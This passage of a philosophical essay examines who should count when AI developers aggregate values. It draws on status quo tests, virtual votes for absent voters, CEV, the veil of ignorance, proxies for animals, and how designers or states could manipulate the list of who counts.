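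Suppose that a company hears from 30% of the people its product affects. A new privacy rule is about to cut this to 20%, so the company starts a survey of non-users that brings it back to 30%. When the rule is later repealed, the company can hear from 40% if it keeps the survey. Someone who would keep it should probably have wanted the survey all along. Someone who would cancel it to save money is being consistent, because the survey costs money every year, unlike the treatment for poisoning, which was permanent. But anyone who would cancel it just to get back to 30% would need a good explanation of why hearing from fewer people is better.

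The test shows only that someone who defends the present list against changes in both directions needs a reason, not that the list is wrong. It also doesn't work against a person who would prefer to count only paying customers, since that person doesn't think the present list is best. Bostrom and Ord restrict it to arguments about consequences, so it doesn't settle whether users have a special right to be heard. They also say it is less decisive for large changes. It is therefore a stronger objection to a company that refuses to survey a few thousand neighbours than to one that refuses to count 10 quintillion insects.

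The test is also limited because it works best for quantities that can move smoothly up or down, such as intelligence. A list of people often follows a rule, such as "everyone who has accepted our terms of service". Dropping some users and adding some non-users would both break that rule, so someone who defends the rule has a reason to oppose both. The dispute is then about whether accepting the terms is a good reason for having a say.

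### What counts as leaving things alone

Judges also have to decide what counts as neutral inaction. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to ten hours' work a day and 60 hours a week. In an influential article, *Lochner's Legacy* (1987), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the Court's main mistake was its choice of baseline. In his view, the justices treated the market under the common law, which judges build up case by case, as part of nature. They therefore saw a law that shifted resources from employers to workers as a departure from neutrality, and the absence of such a law as mere inaction.

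But employers' advantages also depended on law. Property law settled who owned the bakery, and contract law settled which agreements the courts would enforce. A state that did not regulate working hours still enforced those laws, so it was already involved in deciding how long bakers worked.

A company that says it simply uses "the data we have" is in a similar position. Its data depend on what it charges, which languages its product supports and where it advertises. If it sells only in rich countries, it will have no answers from poor ones. The company's earlier decisions helped to create its list of users, even though the list may look like a plain fact by the time an engineer starts training a model.

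Sunstein's history is open to serious challenge. In *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* (2003), Bernstein argues that the justices did not think the common law was part of nature and were not trying to preserve the existing distribution of wealth. Bernstein also denies that the Court later abandoned *Lochner* because it realised it had used the wrong baseline. Some details of the period support this criticism. According to *Lochner and Liberty* (2009), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, the Court accepted rules on washrooms, ceilings and drains in the law at issue in *Lochner* as valid health measures. Three years later it unanimously upheld a ten-hour limit for women working in laundries. A Court that saw every departure from the common law as illegitimate would have had trouble reaching those decisions.

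Sunstein (2003) concedes in *Reply* that the original article was not a work of legal history and calls Bernstein's article an extremely valuable addition. Sunstein still thinks the justices' narrow view of what states could regulate was closely connected with their use of common-law baselines.

Bernstein may well be right about what the justices believed, but the argument about data depends only on the more general claim that a starting point can result from earlier choices. People can still have good reasons for a starting point they created. The justices could have defended their decision by saying that workers and employers should be free to agree on any hours they like, and a company could say openly that it puts its customers first. Both would then be defending a value, so they couldn't claim to be leaving things alone.

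### Leaving people out can also speed up change

The claim about results is easier to test, because we can compare decisions with and without the absent parties. The policy in the earlier example makes 100 users better off by 1 unit each and 40 non-users worse off by 5 units each. If the policy is new, a company that counts only users will adopt it, so leaving out the non-users favours change. If the policy is already in force and somebody proposes repealing it, the same company will keep it.

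| Proposal | Users' total | Non-users' total | Counting only users | Counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the policy | +100 | −200 | Change | No change |
| Repeal the policy | −100 | +200 | No change | Change |

Leaving out the non-users favours the users in both cases. It also favours the status quo only if the users already have what they want. More generally, leaving a party out changes the result only if its interests conflict with those of the people who are included and are large enough to outweigh them.

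The charge of status quo bias is still partly right. A group that has made the decisions for a long time will probably have adopted most of the policies that suit it. Many of the remaining proposals would help others at the group's expense, so the group will reject them. Factory farming is a plausible example, because it already exists and hens would gain from ending it. With a new technology, leaving absent parties out is more likely to favour change, because users would like many of the new options and nobody has yet asked how those options would affect everyone else. Critics who want to slow the release of AI systems and critics who want to abolish cages could therefore both object to leaving absent parties out.

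How a pollster treats missing votes can matter just as much. In the poll of 100 people described earlier, the change passes with 70% if the pollster ignores the 40 missing votes, but loses by 42 to 58 if the pollster counts them as votes for no change. Here, ignoring the people who didn't answer helps those who want change.

### Counting silence as a vote for no change

*Reality-Aware Social Choice* (Shapiro and Talmon, 2017) studies voting rules that give the status quo a special role. The paper starts from the fact that people who vote on a single proposal can always vote no, an option they often lose when there are several proposals. For example, if a government asks people to choose between three new sites for a hospital but doesn't let them vote to keep it where it is, whoever wrote the ballot has ruled out the status quo without a vote.

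An example that Shapiro and Talmon take from earlier work shows how this can go wrong. Nine people rank three proposals, A, B and C, along with the status quo:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | A | Status quo | B | C |
| 4 | C | Status quo | A | B |
| 2 | B | Status quo | C | A |

If the proposal with the most first places wins, C wins because four of the nine people rank it first. But the other five prefer the status quo to C. A majority also prefers the status quo to A, by six to three, and to B, by seven to two, although nobody ranks it first.

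Putting the status quo on the ballot protects only the people who vote. In work on online votes, where one person may create many fake accounts, Gal Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon also required more than a simple majority for any change. Suppose that 20 of 100 voters are fake and a change needs more than 60 votes. Even if all the fake voters support it, it still needs a majority of the real voters, more than 40 of the 80.

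*Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) extends this approach to real voters who don't vote. Its rule adds virtual votes for the status quo and is meant to meet two conditions. Safety requires that a change never pass unless a majority of all real voters, including those who didn't vote, wants it. Liveness requires that the real voters who do vote can bring about a change if they all agree.

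Without fake voters, safety requires one virtual vote for each missing vote. To see why, suppose there are $N$ people, of whom $m$ don't vote and $Y$ vote for the change. The votes against it are the remaining $N-m-Y$ real votes and $m$ virtual ones, so the change passes only if

$$Y > (N - m - Y) + m = N - Y$$

So $Y$ must be more than half of $N$. In the poll, $N$ is 100 and $Y$ is 42, so the change fails. It would need at least 51 supporters among the 60 people who answered.

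Liveness is possible under this rule only if fewer than half of the votes are missing. If 50 of the 100 people had stayed silent and the other 50 had all voted for the change, they would only have tied with the 50 virtual votes, and a tie keeps the status quo. Meir and colleagues prove that no other safe rule can do better. If half the people are silent, all of them might oppose a change that every voter supports, so a rule that lets the change through can't be safe.

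Fake voters make this harder. If $f$ of the $N$ voters are fake and $m$ votes are missing, the rule needs $f+m$ virtual votes, and it can meet both conditions only if $3f+2m$ is less than $N$. For example, with ten fakes among 100 voters, fewer than 35 votes can be missing.

The rule protects a silent majority from an active minority. This is a danger in online votes, where a few enthusiasts can take part many times and most people don't take part at all. But turnout is often so low that the rule would block everything. Meir and colleagues mention a 2006 vote on part of the budget in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5% of about 64,000 eligible people took part. One virtual vote for each missing person would have added about 59,200 votes against every proposal, far more than the roughly 4,800 people who voted. An AI developer that counted every non-user this way could never change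 anything, and counting future people would add even more votes against change.

We can use a less cautious rule if we know something about who is missing. Meir and colleagues show that a large population with no fake voters needs no virtual votes if the voters are a random sample of everyone. This is the assumption of agreement again, and it is just as doubtful when a company hears only from its users. A company could make the assumption true by choosing people at random and getting them to answer, which would protect non-users without giving the status quo an advantage.

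Counting silence as opposition to change also does not help absent parties who need change. If the proposal is to abolish battery cages, the virtual votes cast for hens are votes to keep them caged. If a factory already pollutes a neighbourhood, virtual votes for the neighbours count against making it stop. The rule is neutral in treatment, because it applies the same test to everyone who is missing, but it is far from neutral in effect, because it favours those who have more to fear from new policies than from existing ones.

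The timing of a vote can also reverse which outcome the rule favours. Before a company releases a chatbot, virtual votes for non-users count against the release. Once the chatbot is in use, it becomes the status quo, and the same votes count against withdrawing it. A company could therefore gain a large advantage by releasing a product first and consulting the public later.

In some cases it isn't clear what "no change" means. Suppose a vote on cutting carbon emissions includes virtual votes for the status quo on behalf of people born in 2150. If the status quo is the present policy, those votes support continuing to emit, which will change the climate. If it is the present climate, they support the cut. The poisoned water example depends on the same ambiguity. As Bostrom and Ord point out, "status quo" can mean either the current level of something or whatever will happen if nobody intervenes.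 Whoever sets up the vote has to choose a meaning, and that choice determines which side gets the votes of people who can't object.

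## Can any rule about whom to count avoid being the designer's choice?

Whoever sets up a vote has to decide who can vote and what "no change" means. A designer who would rather not decide alone who can vote could hold an earlier vote on that question, but somebody would have to choose the voters for that one too.

### A vote on who may vote

Arrhenius illustrates the difficulty with the Good Friday Agreement, the peace treaty for Northern Ireland. Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland held referendums on it, while the British government acted for people in Great Britain. A unionist, who wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, might have preferred a referendum across the whole kingdom, or in Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would have called those boundaries arbitrary. Both could be sincere democrats. Voting on which electorate to use wouldn't have helped,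 because the two would also have disagreed about who should take part in that vote.

The political theorist Frederick Whelan described this regress in 1983. He concluded that democratic theory can't settle who belongs to the group that decides, since every democratic decision presupposes such a group. Baum's argument that designers must decide whom an AI learns from has the same structure. Designers who think it would be unfair to impose their own views can reduce their influence by consulting people, but they can't remove it, because they must still choose whom to consult.

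Arrhenius sees no reason why a vote should settle who is affected, just as utilitarians don't think a vote should settle what well-being consists of. We can work out whom a decision affects from a theory of which effects matter and evidence about what the decision will do. Fallout from the Swedish nuclear plant at Barsebäck could have reached Copenhagen whether or not anyone had voted to count the Danes. Arrhenius adds that if only a democratic decision could justify a rule about who votes, nobody could justifiably introduce democracy in a country that lacked it.

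This seems right, and it stops the regress. But the designer still has to choose a theory of which effects matter. A company might count a neighbour's asthma and ignore his dislike of the car's colour, and reasonable people will draw that line in different places. Arrhenius considers letting everyone decide in a single vote what should count as being affected, though he treats this as an ideal that we could approximate but never carry out. Even this vote would need a list of voters, because "everyone" could mean all living adults or could include people not yet born.

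Tännsjö suggests drawing 15 people at random. They would decide by majority vote who should write the constitution, perhaps after a few rounds of the same procedure, and the people they chose would decide who belongs to the electorate. With a lottery, the designer doesn't choose which people are drawn. If 40% of a town's residents didn't use a company's product, about one draw in 2,000 would contain no non-users, and non-users would be the majority in about 21% of draws.

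The designer still decides where the names come from. If the company draws them from its customer records, it will never pick a non-user, and no lottery can pick someone born in 2300. Tännsjö also relies on people being good at finding the morally correct answer, but insiders have a motive to get it wrong when the question is whether to share power with outsiders. If each of the 15 people picked independently has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 79% of the time, but that falls to 21% if each has a 40% chance.

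### Counting everyone alive

A designer could adopt a general rule about whom to count instead of holding a vote. Any such rule will leave some parties better off than others, so none is neutral in its effects. But a rule may still apply the same test to everyone, or be justified without relying on a contested value.

The simplest candidate is to count every living human, as CEV does. Yudkowsky defends this rule mainly because people could agree on it without fighting over who controls the AI. He calls it a Schelling point, an option that stands out enough for people to settle on it without negotiating. People can often agree on a procedure when they can't agree on results. Two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron would each object to an AI with the other's figure built in, but both might accept one that works out the mass from the evidence. Alice and Bob may want different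 futures, but neither has a good argument to persuade Carol that the AI should follow them alone. Counting fewer people would also give those still included reason to fear that they might be dropped next.

People with very different moral views can all want to avoid a fight, so this reason depends less on contested values than a theory of who matters would. But it favors those with the power to start one. Yudkowsky says that mammals are not sponsoring the project, allowing it to go ahead, or getting angry at people who want to take over the world. He leaves out the dead partly because the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". By this standard, counting only male property owners could have been right in any century when nobody else was able to start a fight.

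Yudkowsky doesn't apply the standard strictly. Very young children and tribes that have never heard of AI can't oppose a project either, yet he includes them. He argues that ignoring powerless living people would be unkind, that they will be present in the future the AI shapes, that their relatives might take offence, and that including them keeps the boundary simple. But children not yet born will also live in that future, and hens are powerless too. Of his reasons, only the simple boundary clearly excludes them.

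A simple boundary is worth having, since it is much easier to check whether someone is alive and human than whether a crayfish is sentient. But Moret points out that a humans-only list is itself a specific answer to who counts, even though CEV is meant to avoid building particular values into the AI.

### Letting participants set the weights

A designer can also share the decision with the people who take part. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried this in the WeBuildAI project (2019) with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that sends donated food to organisations that distribute it. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff helped to build computer models of their own priorities, and the models' outputs were counted as votes on where each donation should go. Participants also said how much each group's votes should count.

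This gives participants power over a question that designers usually settle alone, but the designer still has to combine their answers. Suppose ten users and five non-users decide what share of the votes non-users should have. Each user proposes 20% and each non-user proposes 50%. Non-users get 30% of the votes if the designer averages over the 15 people, 35% if the designer averages over the two groups, and 20% if the designer invites only users.

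The rule can treat all participants alike, but it has no test for whether anyone else should count. In the Pittsburgh project, somebody had to decide which groups were stakeholders before anyone could propose a weight for them. People may not disagree much about this first step when the affected parties are few and easy to find, as with a local food charity, but they will disagree far more about it for a chatbot with a billion users.

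### Choosing without knowing who you will be

John Rawls proposed that people choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their position in society. Someone who might be either the passenger in the fast car or the neighbour breathing its exhaust has a reason to consider both.

Laura Weidinger and colleagues tested the idea in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023). Participants belonged to small groups in a harvesting game, in which some members had better positions than others. They chose whether an AI assistant should prioritise the worst-off member or maximise the group's total harvest. People who didn't know their own position chose to help the worst-off more often than people who knew it, and were more likely to keep to their choice after learning how it would affect them.

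The experiment is encouraging about how people treat disadvantaged members of their own group, but it can't show who should belong to the group, because the researchers settled that before the game began. That choice can determine whether someone accepts a policy. Under the earlier policy, 100 users each gain 1 unit and 40 non-users each lose 5. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the 140 people would reject it, because she would expect to lose about 0.7 units. If she knew that she would be one of the users, but not which one, she would expect to gain 1 unit and would accept it.

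When a decision affects who will be born, the designer must also decide whether the person behind the veil is certain to exist. Suppose she has to choose between a future with 10 billion people whose lives are worth 80 units each and one with 801 billion people whose lives are worth 1 unit each. If she is certain to exist, she expects 80 units in the smaller population and 1 in the larger, so she picks the smaller. If she could be any of the 811 billion possible people, and never being born counts as zero, she expects

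$$\frac{10}{811}\times 80 \approx 0.986 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{801}{811}\times 1 \approx 0.988$$

and narrowly prefers the larger. So the veil treats everyone behind it alike, but the designer needs a view on population ethics to decide who stands there. Animals raise the same question. Rawls's imagined choosers don't know which generation they belong to, but none of them has to worry about turning out to be a hen.

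### Weighting parties by the chance that they count

A designer who isn't sure whether a party belongs on the list could give it a weight equal to the probability that it does. If $p$ is the probability that non-users should count as much as users, then $p$ replaces the weight in the earlier example, and the company should reject the policy when $p$ is above 0.5. Giving non-users a weight of zero then requires certainty that they have no claim at all. Very few people could honestly say they are certain of that, so under this rule the usual practice of leaving non-users out is hard to justify.

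But the designer supplies the probabilities. The designer will adopt the policy if they set $p$ at 0.4 and reject it if they set $p$ at 0.6, just as if they had picked the weights directly. Evidence can narrow the range of plausible probabilities for some kinds of uncertainty. Arrhenius suggests adjusting people's influence to the probability that their interests are at stake, so that a one in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000 units might count as much as a certain loss of 1. Engineers can estimate that kind of probability for a reactor accident. But nobody can measure the chance that a hen's pain matters as much as a person's, although research on sentience can settle part of the question.

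Very large populations can also dominate the result. If a designer thinks there is a one in a million chance that an insect counts as much as a person, and weights insects accordingly, 10 quintillion insects will together have about 1,250 times the weight of all living people. The designer could ignore probabilities below some threshold, or cap the total weight of any one group. Both are sensible precautions, but somebody has to set the threshold or cap, and the result may depend entirely on where it is set.

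The rule applies one procedure to every party, but its justification is more open to dispute because it treats uncertainty about what is right like uncertainty about a coin toss. Someone who believes a company owes strangers nothing may not accept that a 10% chance of being mistaken creates a tenth of an obligation.

### Avoiding harm that is cheap to avoid

In 2025, Yip Fai Tse, Peter Singer and two co-authors proposed a more modest rule for animals: we should prevent harm to them when this doesn't require significant sacrifice. They argued that AI systems should therefore have at least basic concern for animal welfare. If asked how to keep mice out of a kitchen, a chatbot following this rule might recommend a method that doesn't injure them and works as well as those that do.

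People can accept this rule without agreeing on how much animals matter. Someone who thinks a mouse's pain matters a thousandth as much as a person's should still prefer to avoid it if nothing else is lost. The argument for the rule therefore relies less on contested values than most arguments do, although anyone who thinks animals don't matter at all would still reject it.

The rule does little for non-users when protecting them would heavily burden users. Suppose the company could prevent all the losses to the 40 non-users if each user lost 0.05 units. Users would lose 5 units in total to avoid a loss of 200, and the rule would probably require the company to act. If each user had to lose 0.5 units, the company could call this significant and refuse, even though a total loss of 50 units would prevent a loss of 200. A designer could define "significant" relative to the size of the harm,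 but that comes close to weighing the two sides in the ordinary way. As it stands, the rule lacks neutrality of treatment, because it puts the interests of the people on the list first.

Responding in 2026 to criticism from Coghlan and Parker, those who made the proposal explained that they had limited it to a basic level of concern for practical reasons, not on principle. They agreed that aiming for different degrees of concern in different uses of AI is valuable. They also argued that taking animals' interests seriously means going beyond the basic level as this becomes feasible and desirable. The proposal is therefore a starting point meant to lead to more protection, which answers much of the worry that it would permanently put animals last. But the developer would still largely decide when more protection had become feasible.

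### Acting only where every reasonable list agrees

The most cautious rule is to act only when the same option is best under every reasonable list of whom to count. A software fix that stops crashes and harms nobody would pass whether the company counted its users, the whole town or every sentient being. When the rule selects an option, people with different views about standing can all accept that choice, so this rule comes closest to neutrality of justification.

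A rule that gives a verdict only when all reasonable lists of whom to count agree will often give none. The policy that harms non-users scores +100 if only users count and −100 if everyone does. If both lists are reasonable, the rule neither supports nor rejects the policy. Adding another list can never increase the number of cases in which all the lists agree, and will often reduce it. A list containing only the company's chief executive would in effect give her a veto, so somebody has to decide which lists are reasonable. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, face the same difficulty with political questions. They consider having chatbots present every reasonable viewpoint, an idea from Rawls, but note that he deliberately left "reasonable" vague and that defining it is contentious.

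The designer also has to decide what happens in the remaining cases. Leaving matters alone, as CEV would, works for pizza toppings but much less well for exhaust fumes. A car has to travel at some speed, and the neighbour can't choose separate air. Fisher and colleagues argue that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. Here it would favour whichever side already has the policy it wants.

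### Speaking for a party or leaving it out

Several of these rules require somebody to state what absent parties want, or at least what would be good for them. A designer might object that this imposes more of the designer's own views than leaving those parties out would, because it takes many decisions instead of one. Baum notes, for example, that using proxies raises further questions about whom to appoint and how to measure what they report.

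The possible answers for animals show how much is left to the designer's choice. *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* sets out a range of targets, from broad principles such as compassion to specific outcomes such as replacing all animal farming with meat grown from cells. One target in between is based on the assumptions that an animal's capacity for well-being rises in proportion to its number of neurons, and that a minute of excruciating pain is as bad as 100 hours of annoying pain. A person has roughly 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 0.2 billion, so a chicken would count about a four-hundredth as much as a person. A minute of excruciating pain for a chicken would then be as bad as 15 minutes of annoying pain for a person. A proxy who thought that equal pains matter equally would put the figure at 100 hours.

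Computers don't remove this disagreement. *AI for One Welfare*, an article on tools for assessing farm animal welfare, warns that such tools may apply their own ethical principles, explicitly or implicitly. Given the same data from a barn, a tool that puts human interests first and one that focuses on suffering could make different recommendations.

But the number of decisions is a poor measure of how much a designer imposes. In a weighted sum, leaving a party out has the same effect as appointing a proxy who always reports that it has nothing to gain or lose. If a decision changes a party's welfare by $v$ and a proxy estimates the change as $e$, the proxy is closer to the truth than silence whenever

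$$|e - v| < |v|$$

If each non-user loses 5 units, any estimate of a loss between 0 and 10 units is more accurate than leaving them out, which treats their loss as 0. Even a fairly careless proxy could meet that standard.

A closer estimate doesn't always produce a better decision, however. Suppose a proxy reports that each of the 40 non-users will lose 3 units, which brings the policy's total to −20:

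| Real loss to each non-user | Real total | Right decision | If the company leaves them out | If it believes the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units | −100 | Reject | Adopts wrongly | Rejects rightly |
| 1 unit | +60 | Adopt | Adopts rightly | Rejects wrongly |

In the first case the proxy prevents a harmful policy, and in the second it blocks a good one. Whether it is worse to ignore non-users wrongly or to exaggerate their losses depends on how much is at stake and who suffers. Non-users bear the loss if a company wrongly ignores them, while a proxy that exaggerates their losses deprives users of a benefit, and users are on the list and can complain.

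The two mistakes also differ in how easily others can notice them. A proxy for hens has to make claims about them, which critics can check by inspecting the barn. If nobody says anything about hens, critics have no claim to check. Animal Ethics similarly argues that deciding who matters also decides which harms will remain invisible.

This favours using proxies for non-users and for many animals, with two reservations. A company can ask non-users directly, which is better than having someone guess on their behalf. For very large populations, a small mistake about each member can decide the combined result. If a proxy is wrong by a thousandth of a unit about each of 10 quintillion insects, the total error is 10 quadrillion units, more than a million units for every person alive. Leaving the insects out could produce an equally large error, but a proxy with that much influence would also be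 an attractive target for bribery. A cap on the group's total weight would limit the damage from mistakes or bribes.

### What follows if every rule is someone's choice

Yudkowsky imagines a sceptic who argues that fairness is an illusion, because whoever combines people's wishes also decides how to combine them, so any claim to a higher justice is sophistry. Yudkowsky answers that a person who builds a powerful AI can still try not to be a jerk about it. Asking everyone what they want would be the builder's own choice, just as becoming emperor of the universe would be, but only asking would be decent.

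A rule about whom to count can be more or less neutral even if a designer has to choose it. Somebody has to appoint a judge, but that doesn't excuse the judge for favouring a friend. Fisher and colleagues make a similar argument about political neutrality. They think complete neutrality is impossible, partly because moderate views are political positions too, and partly because nobody can be sure of an action's consequences or the real intentions behind it. But they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they propose eight ways to get closer to it. Arrhenius likewise observes that we can use the idea of a tall person without being able to measure height exactly.

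We can compare rules about whom to count by how closely each rule's test matches the reason for having it. One car company might survey a random sample of people living along its routes because they are exposed to the exhaust, while another learns only from passengers because their data are easy to collect. A designer picked both rules, and each applies one test to everyone, but only the first company can justify its rule to a neighbour by pointing to what its cars do to him.

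Some of the methods that Fisher and colleagues propose for political bias don't solve the problem of whom to count. One is to have a chatbot give much the same answer whatever it knows about the person asking. This resembles neutrality of treatment, and they rate it well on fairness, safety, clarity and usefulness. But a chatbot could treat left and right equally and still ignore hens if both sides ignore them. Another method is to offer people a choice of many systems with different leanings. That gives users more freedom, but it doesn't help a job applicant when the employer chooses the system.

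Disclosure applies better here. A company could publish whom it consulted, whom its product affects, and why the two lists differ. Fisher and colleagues think labelling a chatbot's bias helps people understand and judge its answers, but doesn't make the answers fair or safe. Similarly, disclosing that a company ignores non-users doesn't change how it treats them. The disclosure is useful mainly to journalists, regulators and non-users who can act on it. Publishing the lists also takes very little effort, so a refusal to do so would be informative.

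A designer can also make the list of who counts easy to revise. Yudkowsky suggests that if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and given it their own values, it would have pursued glorious deaths in battle forever. We may be making mistakes that will look just as bad to our descendants, so it seems unwise to make any list permanent.

But people who can revise a result can also interfere with it. If the Greeks had looked at the AI's plans in advance, they might have been horrified to find no glorious deaths in them and changed the plans, but if they had virtuously refused to look, they might have missed a fault that destroyed their world. Yudkowsky suggests a compromise in which one person sees the result and can only let it go ahead or stop it. Similarly, a company could let an outside reviewer halt a decision that ignores an affected group, but not write a new one.

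Revision can't undo every mistake, either. A company that adds non-users to its list next year can change the car's speed from then on, but if a government buries nuclear waste cheaply and only later adds future people to its list, the waste may be very hard to recover. This is a reason for longer lists, or at least more caution, when a decision is hard to reverse.

### Control over the list as a source of power

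Whoever decides whom to count can abuse that choice. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, lists ways people could change the result of an aggregation by changing its inputs. Designers could give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions, or group people the way politicians gerrymander electoral districts. In American politics, the parties' positions on statehood for the District of Columbia have matched their own interests.

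It can be hard to prove that a designer has done this, because several lists may be defensible. Baum points out that designers could work out which defensible option gives the result they want and then choose it. Suppose a company's executives want to release a faster car. They might count only passengers and say that owners should control their own property. When they later want permission to build a noisy test track, they might survey the whole region, where most people live too far away to hear it, and say that everyone deserves a voice. Each argument is reasonable on its own, so people would have to compare them to see the motive. This is another reason to publish lists and the arguments for them, so that others can hold a company to its earlier reasons.

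People outside the company can manipulate standing too. If a system follows the values of everyone alive, someone can change what it does by killing people who hold other values. Baum imagines one country that builds a powerful AI system giving standing to all living humans, while another invests in weapons. The second country then kills everyone in the first, and the system follows the survivors' values. A group could also add supporters by having more children or, if AI systems had standing, by copying a program onto more computers.

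Past violence has the same effect, although no one intended that effect. Baum observes that Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations than other populations do. Without the killings that accompanied colonisation, their descendants would make up a larger share of the people alive today, and a system that learned from everyone alive might give more protection to animals and to people not yet born. This is a serious problem for the idea that counting all living humans is a neutral starting point.

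The rule "count everyone alive" gives no grounds for condemning any of this, since it doesn't count the dead. Baum therefore argues that designers need a separate ethical standard to distinguish good ways of changing the result, such as campaigning for votes for women, from bad ones, such as murder. They can't derive that standard from society's combined values, because they need it to decide whose values to combine. One possibility is a hybrid system designed mainly to make experience as good as possible overall, which follows people's combined preferences only where doing so doesn't make experience significantly worse overall. This would give a hen some protection even if no voter cared about her.

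The designer would also have to choose the separate standard, so the justification for a hybrid is no more neutral than the justification for a list. But a hybrid is harder to manipulate by removing voters, since their suffering and lost happiness would count against the plan. A company can also make manipulation harder by separating the people who draw up the list from the people who want a particular result. It could ask an outside group to decide who its products affect before anyone has proposed a policy. The company would still have to choose the group, but it couldn't easily choose one to favour a policy that didn't yet exist.
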